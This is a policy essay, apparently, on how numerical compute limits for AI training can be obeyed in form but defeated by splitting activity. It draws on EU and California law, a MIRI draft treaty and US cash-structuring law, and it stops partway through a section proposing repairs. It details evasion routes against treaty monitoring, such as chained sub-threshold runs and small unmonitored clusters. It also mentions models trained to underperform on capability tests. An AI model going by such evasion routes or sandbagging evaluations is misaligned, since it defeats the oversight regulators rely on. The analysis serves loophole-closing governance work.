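# Structuring AI activity to stay just below treaty thresholds

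## Numerical limits on AI and how they can be obeyed but defeated

A numerical limit on AI is a legal rule that attaches consequences to a quantity, usually the amount of computation used to build a model. The EU and California have such limits in force, and researchers have drafted an international agreement that would use one as an outright cap. These limits are appealing because anyone with the right records can check compliance by arithmetic. But someone can sometimes split a restricted activity into several smaller ones, each below the limit, and so comply with the rule while getting the result its drafters wanted to prevent. Banking regulators, naval negotiators and tax authorities all faced this problem before it arose in AI.

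### What the numbers count

The models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the model's output for a given input. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. They then do post-training, which consists of further, usually smaller stages such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

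Compute is the computing work that all this takes. Its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. The speed of a chip, in FLOP per second, is then the speed of the car, and the total follows:

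training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second of each chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

A developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 FLOP per second, might get 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The total can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes both methods and suggests checking one against the other.

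### Why compute stands in for capability

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they use compute as a stand-in for these abilities because the two tend to rise together. The evidence is a set of regularities called scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Regulators therefore can't tell from a FLOP total whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, but they can use it to pick out the models most likely to have abilities that nobody predicted.

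Compute also has practical advantages. Developers must budget it before training starts, so they know in advance whether they will cross a threshold. Outsiders can check it, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can work out a customer's total without seeing the model. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold leaves universities and small firms alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

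An alternative to numerical limits is to test what a model can do and regulate it based on the results. Such tests address the actual concern more directly, but they work only once the model exists, they are poor at showing that a model lacks an ability, and two competent teams can get different results. A developer can also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter.

The link between compute and capability has weakened, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes in a post written with Google DeepMind policy staff that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its law. Developers then learned to get large gains from small amounts of post-training. OpenAI's o1-high, probably GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more computing time per answer, scored 77% on a hard science benchmark where GPT-4o had scored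 48%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably used less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation has weakened but still call compute the best measure available before a model's release. They advise using it to find the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time, rather than tying a number to a fixed level of ability.

### The numbers now in law

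| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 | The model counts as "general-purpose" if it can also generate language or images | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | A presumption of "high-impact capabilities", with duties to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | In force |
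| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | Safety duties for the developer | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
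| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Export-control requirements | The Trump administration dropped it in 2025 |

The EU figure was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect that day and mainly postponed duties for "high-risk" systems. Its text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

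The 10^25 threshold may no longer be the right one. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that roughly 30 publicly available models exceeded it in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Commission can change the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so but had not received a commitment.

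In the United States, regulation of the most powerful AI models is happening mainly in the states. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had joined California in enacting laws on these models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Congress may override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

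These laws impose paperwork, testing and supervision on developers who cross a compute threshold, but none of them bans training. No treaty sets a compute threshold. The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, agreed in October 2023, is voluntary and refers to "the most advanced AI systems" without giving a FLOP figure.

### Why treaty drafters want a bright line

A bright-line threshold is a numerical limit that someone has either crossed or not, whatever the circumstances. Legal theorists would call it a rule, as opposed to a standard such as "reasonable care", whose meaning a judge decides after the fact.

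Disputes over compliance would be shorter under a numerical limit than under a ban on "dangerously capable" models. If one government accused another of training such a model, the accused government would answer, perhaps correctly, that its own evaluators had found nothing alarming. Governments seldom have a court that both must obey, so each side's allies would support it, and any inspection or sanction would be delayed by a diplomatic dispute that could last longer than the training run. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the run either exceeded the limit or did not, and the treaty can specify in advance what happens if it did. The accused government can still lie about the total, but chip records and electricity bills provide evidence of it.

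*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that the usual estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU also counts other compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. Two people counting honestly could therefore report different totals for the same model. Treaty drafters can fix this by defining what counts, but every definition has to settle where one run, model or developer ends and the next begins, and a developer who wants to stay under the threshold will look for those boundaries.

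### Structuring

Structuring means splitting one activity into several smaller ones so that none reaches a threshold. The term comes from American law on cash deposits and is already used in AI policy, where some proposals would have regulators also monitor compute use below the threshold to detect structuring or outsourcing. AI activity can be structured in three ways.

One way to stay under a per-run cap is to split training over time. Developers routinely save a model's parameters partway through training, in case of a crash, and resume from the saved copy. A pause between two runs is therefore physically the same as a pause within one run. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP per run, a developer could train a model with a total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in three runs of 7 × 10^24, each continuing from the last.

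A firm can also stay below a compute threshold by building on someone else's model. Some developers publish open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download, run and train further, and a firm that starts from these needs compute only for its own additional training. Distillation is a related method in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI observes that policies typically count only the student's compute. In the EU, however, a firm that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties once its own compute exceeds a third of the original's, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

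The remaining way to stay below a limit is to split the work among subsidiaries, partners, data centres or cloud accounts so that each stays under it. Companies rent compute remotely, and the owner of the chips, the firm that rents them and the firm that ends up with the model may be in three different countries. A rule can treat entities linked by ownership or control as one, but this helps only where the links are visible.

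These forms of avoidance can also be combined. For example, an affiliate can start from weights that its sister company published six months earlier. Lowering the threshold does not prevent any of them, because developers trying to avoid it can divide the work into more pieces. It also brings in more developers who were never trying to avoid it. An aggregation rule addresses the problem directly by adding separate activities together before comparing them with the threshold, but it is difficult to know which activities belong together.

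### Three histories behind one figure

An inspector might find that a developer's records show 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^25. That figure could have come about in quite different ways.

The developer may have used 3 × 10^25 operations and hidden most of them. Such concealment is a breach even if the paperwork is in order. Better definitions don't prevent it, but detection helps. Erben and colleagues treat checking a declared total and checking that no undeclared runs exist as separate problems. The possible methods they discuss include monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

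Or the developer may have reported every operation truthfully, stopped at 8 × 10^24 because the threshold was 10^25, and had an affiliate continue from there. This is structuring in the strict sense, and the developer has complied with the rule if it applies to each run or each company separately.

A developer may also end up under the threshold simply through competent engineering, without having thought about the limit. Companies distil models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run, and Meta produced the smaller models in its Llama 4 family partly by distilling a much larger one called Behemoth. By one estimate in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a result that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later.

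Concealment differs factually from structuring and ordinary efficiency, and an inspector with enough access can establish the difference. Structuring and efficiency may involve exactly the same steps, taken for different reasons. A purpose test, which depends on why someone arranged things as they did, can distinguish them. So can some anti-circumvention clauses, which forbid or disregard arrangements that defeat a limit while obeying its wording. But then somebody has to establish a motive, probably a foreign government's, and the bright line was meant to avoid that kind of argument. A mechanical aggregation rule avoids arguments about motive, but it also covers developers who had innocent reasons.

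### Four questions to put to any limit

Where a limit is open to structuring depends on how its drafters answered four questions. The same questions apply to naval treaties, banking laws and caps on AI training.

1. What is the unit counted? It might be a training run, a model, a chip, a ship or a deposit.
2. Over what period does the count run, and what starts it again from zero?
3. Across which entities does it add up?
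4. Who decides? Sometimes anyone with the records can do the sum. Sometimes an official, a court or a committee of the parties has to judge whether two things are really one.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act shows how the answers fit together. Its unit is the model, with all of its training compute added up, so splitting one model's training into stages should not help a developer avoid the threshold. The period ends at deployment, so if a developer keeps updating a model, it becomes hard to say when an update amounts to a new one. The entity is the provider, subject to the one-third test for firms that modify someone else's model. The provider calculates the total, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The EU can therefore tolerate a threshold that misses some models. A treaty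 cap designed to work without anyone's decision would not include a power to add them.

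## Cash deposits under $10,000: the law that named structuring

American law deals with split cash deposits in two ways. Banks must add certain deposits together before comparing the total with $10,000, and anyone who splits a deposit to avoid a report commits a crime. Both provisions date from the late 1980s, so there is a long record of what each one catches and what burdens it imposes.

### What a bank adds up

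Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, when criminals were making growing use of banks, and left the Treasury to decide which cash transactions banks had to report. The Treasury set the line at $10,000 in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation, which would have taken it to about $72,880 by 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

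When a cash transaction exceeds $10,000, the bank sends a currency transaction report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the system. The report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person handling the cash. Most reports concern lawful activity, and filing one is not an accusation. Investigators mainly search them for people they are already looking into. FinCEN received 20.5 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024 (FinCEN 2025).

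In 1987 the Treasury responded to customers who split their deposits by requiring banks to add some transactions together. The rule is now section 1010.313 of title 31 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Aggregation*, as of 13 August 2026). A bank must add up the cash transactions at all its domestic branches that it knows are by or on behalf of the same person in one business day, totaling cash in and cash out separately. If either total is more than $10,000, the bank reports those transactions as a single transaction. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count as the next business day's.

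The words "by or on behalf of" cover both the person who makes a deposit and the person it is made for. A bookkeeper who deposits $6,000 for each of two clients on the same morning has deposited $12,000, so the bank must file a report even though each client's deposit was well under the threshold.

Now take a customer with $27,000 in cash who deposits it as three sums of $9,000.

| Where and when the three deposits go in | Report due? | Reason |
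|---|---|---|
| Three branches of one bank, same day | Yes, if the bank knows they are for one person | The branches count as one bank, and the total is $27,000 |
| One bank, on Friday night, Saturday and Sunday | Yes, on the same condition | All three count as Monday's deposits |
| One bank, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | No | No single day's total passes $10,000 |
| Three unrelated banks, same day | No | Each bank knows only about its own $9,000 |

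If the Treasury totaled deposits over a week, it would count Monday and Wednesday deposits together, but it would also get a report every week on a shop that deposits $1,500 a day, or $10,500 over seven days. A customer who wanted to avoid reports could still space deposits eight days apart.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to consider motive, and banks can automate much of it, but it still takes them some effort. The banks that GAO interviewed disagreed about when they had to start recording who was making a transaction. Some did it for every transaction, some from $500, and three large banks only above $10,000. One large bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties, which it broke up by region. Some investigators told GAO that very large combined reports can lump unrelated people together and make the money harder to trace. FinCEN agreed in 2024 to simplify and clarify the requirement.

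Currency reports that combine several transactions are common in criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Its *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) covers investigations opened in fiscal 2025. Of those with a currency report on a main suspect, 89.1% had at least one combined report. The figure doesn't show how many of those suspects had been splitting deposits, since any busy cash business also produces combined reports.

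The word "person" in the formula is also ambiguous. Adding up deposits doesn't settle whether companies with a common owner count as one depositor or several. FinCEN had to issue guidance on this after a ruling about someone with three incorporated companies, each with its own tax number and accounts, who habitually paid one company's expenses from another's funds.

### The offence of splitting

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The law, now *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. § 5324), bans structuring a transaction, helping to structure one or trying to, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was breaking another federal law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The Treasury's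 regulation, *Structured transactions* (eCFR, section 1010.314), repeats the ban with the same purpose test.

The definition of structuring covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days and "in any manner", so long as the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. It can apply even if no single bank handles more than $10,000 of a person's cash in a day.

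This changes the last two rows of the table. The customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday commits a felony if the aim is to keep the bank from filing, but commits no offence if their shop simply took in $9,000 on each of those days, even though the bank statement would be identical. The customer who uses three branches on one day also commits the crime if the aim is evasion, even though the bank adds the deposits up and files anyway, because an attempt is enough. The law applies even if the cash was earned legally.

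Banks are also responsible for detecting structuring. In 1992 Congress authorised another kind of filing, the suspicious activity report. A bank must file one when one or more transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they were designed to evade a currency report. FinCEN received 4.7 million suspicious activity reports of all kinds in fiscal 2024. According to GAO, institutions used such reports to flag more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each year from 2019 to 2023.

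A $9,900 cash deposit does not by itself require a bank to file a suspicious activity report. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued in October with four other regulators, even a series of transactions at or near $10,000 does not require a filing unless something suggests that the customer is trying to avoid cash reporting rules. The bank also need not document why it decided against filing.

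Banks file a currency report when a cash transaction exceeds $10,000 and a suspicious activity report when an employee judges a transaction suspicious. The second kind starts far more cases. Among IRS criminal investigations that began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency report. The $10,000 threshold is still useful, because a launderer who could deposit $500,000 at once without a report would have no reason to split it into smaller deposits. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to stay under it, and many of the officials said that this makes the criminals easier to detect.

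### Ratzlaf and the word "willfully"

In October 1988 the gambler Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He learned that the banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought several cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank, and took them to the casino.

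A jury convicted Ratzlaf. The trial judge had told the jurors that the government must prove he knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to get around it, but not that he knew splitting the transactions was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court divided five to four on whether the government had to prove that as well.

The dispute arose because section 5324 banned structuring, but the criminal penalty was in a different section, which covered anyone "willfully violating" any of the reporting provisions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that "willfully" had to add a requirement. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so the word would be redundant if it meant only that. Appeals courts had read the same word, applied to neighbouring provisions, to require a purpose to disobey the law. On that reading,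 Ratzlaf could be convicted only if he had known that structuring was a crime.

The government answered that no ordinary person structures cash innocently. Ginsburg gave examples of people who might. A small business owner who fears a tax audit might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once. Others might keep deposits small for fear that a report will attract burglars, or so that a former spouse won't learn about the money. The majority also cited an 1873 case about a two-cent stamp tax on cheques of $20 or more. A man who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques owed no tax and had committed no fraud. Avoiding a threshold had often been legal, and a customer had no obvious way to know that this one was different. In 1988 the Treasury had proposed that banks notify customers of the ban, but it later withdrew the proposal.

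Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, argued that someone who splits a deposit to avoid a report necessarily knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and is acting to deprive it of information it is entitled to. Not knowing that the splitting is itself a crime, he argued, is ordinary ignorance of the law, which is no defense. He noted that nine other appeals courts had sided with the government, and predicted that convictions would become difficult or impossible in most cases. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer what defendants knew from what they did, as they do in other cases.

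The disagreement is about whether wanting to avoid a report is already a guilty purpose, and Congress decided that it is. In September 1994, eight months after the ruling, it gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which omitted the word "willfully". Since then the government has had to prove that a defendant structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. The business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week commits a crime under this test. The government's lawyer had already conceded to the justices that she would be guilty unless some special exemption applied.

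### Seized accounts

She also turned out to be a typical target. Ratzlaf applied only to criminal convictions, and the government could still pursue the money through civil forfeiture, which lets it take property connected with an offence without convicting the owner. Congress had never limited that power to willful violations. Agents needed a warrant based on probable cause to seize an account. To keep the money, the government had to show that a violation was more likely than not.

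*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, examined how the agency had used this power. TIGTA randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS had made civil seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, mainly for structuring. It dropped five that did not fit and could not determine the source of the money in 23 more. In 252 of the remaining 278 investigations, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or was involved in other illegal activity. If all 23 unclear cases had involved crime, the figure would still have been 84%.

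The IRS established tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, about $74,000 a case. Of the 252 owners, 210 were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, shops and petrol stations.

The word "lawful" needs qualifying. The auditors found the pattern of transactions in many of these cases compelling and thought it might point to tax avoidance, but the IRS generally did not refer the cases for a tax audit, so nobody knows how many owners were avoiding tax. Some of them had surely split their deposits to avoid the reports, which is an offence whatever the source of the money. Richard Weber, who ran the IRS's criminal investigation division, made this argument in reply to the audit. In a passage quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, he wrote that the division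 had never broken the structuring laws, because those laws do not distinguish legal from illegal money.

The agents' method of establishing purpose is harder to defend. They inferred it mainly from the pattern of deposits, seized the account, and in most cases interviewed the owner only afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner offered a defense or explanation that the auditors judged realistic, and in 43 of those they found no sign that anyone had considered it. Judges almost never had to decide whether the agents had read an owner's motives correctly. Of the 252 owners with lawful money, only one pursued the case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. The rest settled, gave up or lost by default.

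Under a sharing program, state, local and other federal agencies received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases from fiscal 2012 to 2015. Some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures, which meant taking the money early and negotiating a settlement.

In October 2014, days before a *New York Times* article about the practice, the IRS announced internally that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone unless there were exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015, although they had already been declining. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. Starting in June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters telling owners that they could ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit report.

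Congress put the restriction into law in 2019, in the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or if someone structured the cash to conceal a different crime. The restriction doesn't apply to other agencies, and splitting legally earned cash to avoid a report is still a felony.

### Has the $10,000 line moved?

The $10,000 threshold had not been raised as of September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Bessent also wanted the threshold to depend on how long a bank had known the customer. That would replace the single threshold with several, and banks would have to agree on when a relationship began.

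Bills in Congress would go further. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a Senate bill, would have the Treasury raise each $10,000 threshold in these regulations to $30,000. The House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would do the same and update the figure every five years. At $30,000, the customer with $27,000 could deposit it all at once without triggering a currency report, and so would have no reason to split it. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have removed at least 90% of currency reports in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to look up only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023, so many of the removed reports would have gone unread anyway.

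In one region the reporting threshold has effectively fallen. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reported in September that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. The Treasury can issue such orders for a particular area if it has reasonable grounds to think them necessary, including to prevent evasion. To move $27,000 while staying below $1,000 each time, our customer would need at least 28 transactions, where three were enough before. That makes splitting much more laborious, but it also leads to reports on people who are just cashing their wages.

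### From bank customers to governments

A formula for adding deposits together is easy to apply, but everyone can see that it stops at midnight and doesn't cover other banks. The Treasury can move those limits but not remove them. The offence in section 5324 depends on the customer's motive instead, so it has no such limits, but the seizures show how badly officials can misjudge motive even when they have warrants, bank records and the power to interview the owner.

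A treaty on AI training could borrow the rule that adds transactions together fairly directly, by treating all of a developer's data centres as one and totalling its training over a fixed period. The offence of splitting transactions to avoid reporting depends on institutions that mostly don't exist between states.

The bank may be the most important part of the cash-reporting system. In Ratzlaf, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Treasury could have required customers to report their own transactions but chose to put the duty on financial institutions. A bank handles the cash, keeps its own records and faces penalties if it fails to file. Cloud providers are the nearest counterpart in AI. But a government that trains a model in its own data centre is both customer and provider, so no third party keeps separate records.

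An AI treaty would also have no prosecutor. If one government suspects another of splitting a training run, it can complain, ask for an inspection if the treaty provides for one, or retaliate. It can't get a warrant, and it can't simply sue, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have consented. Some treaties, notably tax treaties, do include purpose tests, but national authorities and courts apply those tests to companies and individuals within their jurisdiction.

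Mistakes in enforcing an AI treaty would also probably favor the accused. The IRS's mistakes hurt people who could not afford a fight over $74,000, which is one reason they went on for years. A state accused of structuring its AI training can hire plenty of lawyers, call the accusation political, or leave the treaty. Its treaty partners would know this before accusing it, and would be tempted to let doubtful cases go.

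## One training run turned into several: the draft agreement's training cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of a treaty that would cap AI training. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The draft comes from four members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI and campaigns for such a halt.

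The authors believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably end in catastrophe. A government that doubted this but wanted a cap for another reason would face the same counting problems. The authors also concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, call their numbers guesses, and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would have to write.

### The three limits

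Article II defines three thresholds, and Article IV attaches the consequences.

| Compute in one run (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report and no approval |
| Above 10^22 | Report in advance, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^23, if the run is post-training | Ban |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |

The advance report goes to the coalition's technical body and must include the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical models or self-driving cars.

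Chips can perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Under Article II, a developer must report the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation rather than half of one, so a developer can't use 8-bit arithmetic to do more operations within the same FLOP limit.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the team chose these numbers. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but that is known only after training, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and scaling laws can't supply the figure because they forecast error rates, not abilities, and assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The team therefore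 set the ban's threshold low, and compared its choice to braking in fog when you know there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

The ban at 10^24 is somewhat below the estimated compute of two strong models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A 10^24 run would cost around a million dollars. The team wanted some margin because it expected one or two years of technical progress before any agreement took effect. It gave little weight to ease of monitoring, which favored a higher number because inspectors can spot 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run far more easily than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run.

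The reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. The post-training limit is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but the authors think governments could stop people from training them much further.

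### Where one run ends

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This definition establishes which kinds of computing count, but not when one run ends and another begins.

The mechanics of training also don't settle whether a job is one run or several, since developers can stop it and resume from a saved file. The file holds the parameters, running averages of recent adjustments to each parameter, the position in the data, and a few settings. Once the software restores these, its next adjustment is practically the same as it would have been without the break.

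For a model with 20 billion parameters, a file storing every parameter and its two running averages at four bytes per number would be 240 gigabytes. At two gigabytes a second, saving the file would take two minutes and loading it again two more, so a developer who paused training once a week would lose about 0.04% of the week.

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. But an explosion lasts a fraction of a second and can't be interrupted, whereas a training run can be stopped and resumed later. A cap per training run therefore lacks the natural unit that a cap per test has.

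The draft suggests in one place that a paused run is still the same run when it resumes. The technical body can order a pause and later let the developer proceed, which would make no sense if the work after the pause were a new run. A government could use this argument against a developer who paused by choice. The developer could reply that it had finished one run and started another with a different mix of data and new settings, as developers routinely do. Articles II and IV give no test for deciding who is right.

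Scher and colleagues probably meant the cap to apply to the whole model, because their commentary describes the thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI. But the binding text of Article IV bans "any training run exceeding the Strict Threshold", and another paragraph of the article lets runs below 10^22 go ahead without oversight. Neither Article IV nor Article V adds together successive runs on the same weights. Article V does forbid governments to break up groups of chips to escape monitoring, but the draft has no matching rule about runs.

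The later versions leave the gap open. The revised full text keeps the same three limits. A shorter version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference refers readers to the full paper for the treaty's wording. An undated text of Article IV on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that makes the same case, also counts each run separately. MIRI had listed no newer edition among its governance team's posts by September 2026.

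Two other provisions come close to covering split runs. Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but splitting a run by saving a file and loading it again needs no research. Under Article II, the parties presume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That would spare the coalition the argument about motive that caused so much trouble in the American cash cases, but the presumption applies only after someone has broken a limit, and a developer who splits a run has not broken one.

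The post-training limit does make splitting harder. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, stops, and wants to spend the same amount again on the same weights. If the extra work is a new run, it is post-training at nine times the limit. If the developer insists that it is still pre-training, it looks like the rest of the original run, and the total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the ban. The developer can still add 10^23 FLOP at a time, but going from 10^24 to 10^25 would take ninety extra runs, each needing the inspectors' approval, compared with nine runs under a plain cap of 10^24 per run. To avoid the inspectors as well, the developer has to keep each addition under 10^22 FLOP.

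### Twenty years on sixteen chips

Under the draft, a group of chips can stay outside monitored facilities only if its combined speed is no more than that of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI developers use widely, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do up to 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would get half of that in practice:

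16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table. The twenty-cluster column generously assumes that the clusters share the work perfectly.

| Total compute (FLOP) | One cluster of 16 H100s | Twenty such clusters | A data centre with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7.3 days | 9 hours | 17 minutes |
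| 10^23 | 73 days | 4 days | 3 hours |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 5 weeks | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 1 year | 12 days |

A developer who wanted to reach 10^25 FLOP without filing a report would need about a thousand runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each. On one small cluster, that means a new run every week for twenty years. The chips would wear out and the model's design would be obsolete long before the end. MIRI's team thought that even the two years needed to reach 10^24 FLOP would be unprecedentedly long and might attract attention.

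In the data centre, a thousand runs of 17 minutes each would take twelve days. But the draft puts data centres under continuous on-site monitoring, so inspectors could see the chips doing run after run on the same weights. With only the ban at 10^24, the developer could split the job into large runs and describe each one as a lawful project. Because the draft also sets a reporting threshold a hundred times lower, every large run needs approval, and the developer has to choose between a thousand tiny runs in front of inspectors and a small cluster that takes decades.

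Under the draft, inspectors must make sure that chips aren't doing anything prohibited, and each 17-minute run is permitted. They would still have to decide that a thousand permitted runs add up to a prohibited one, and the draft includes no method for doing so.

The lower threshold also protects less than it appears to, because it limits each unreported run rather than the total compute put into a model. MIRI's team described its thresholds as a gamble, in part that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP, even using illegally developed algorithms. But with fifty runs in a row, the owner of a single small cluster could put 5 × 10^23 FLOP into one model in a year, half the banned amount, without any inspection. The gamble should therefore be that nobody could build superintelligence with 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

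Twenty clusters, at roughly $10 million in 2025 prices, could in principle do in one year what takes a single cluster twenty. They would have to train at the same time and keep combining their results, because if the run were split in sequence, each piece would have to wait for the weights from the previous one. Training at the same time is harder to engineer, and under the draft, chips that are networked to work together count as one cluster.

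### Adding up a model's ancestry

The most direct repair is to make every model carry a running total:

total for the new model = total for the model it started from + FLOP in the new run

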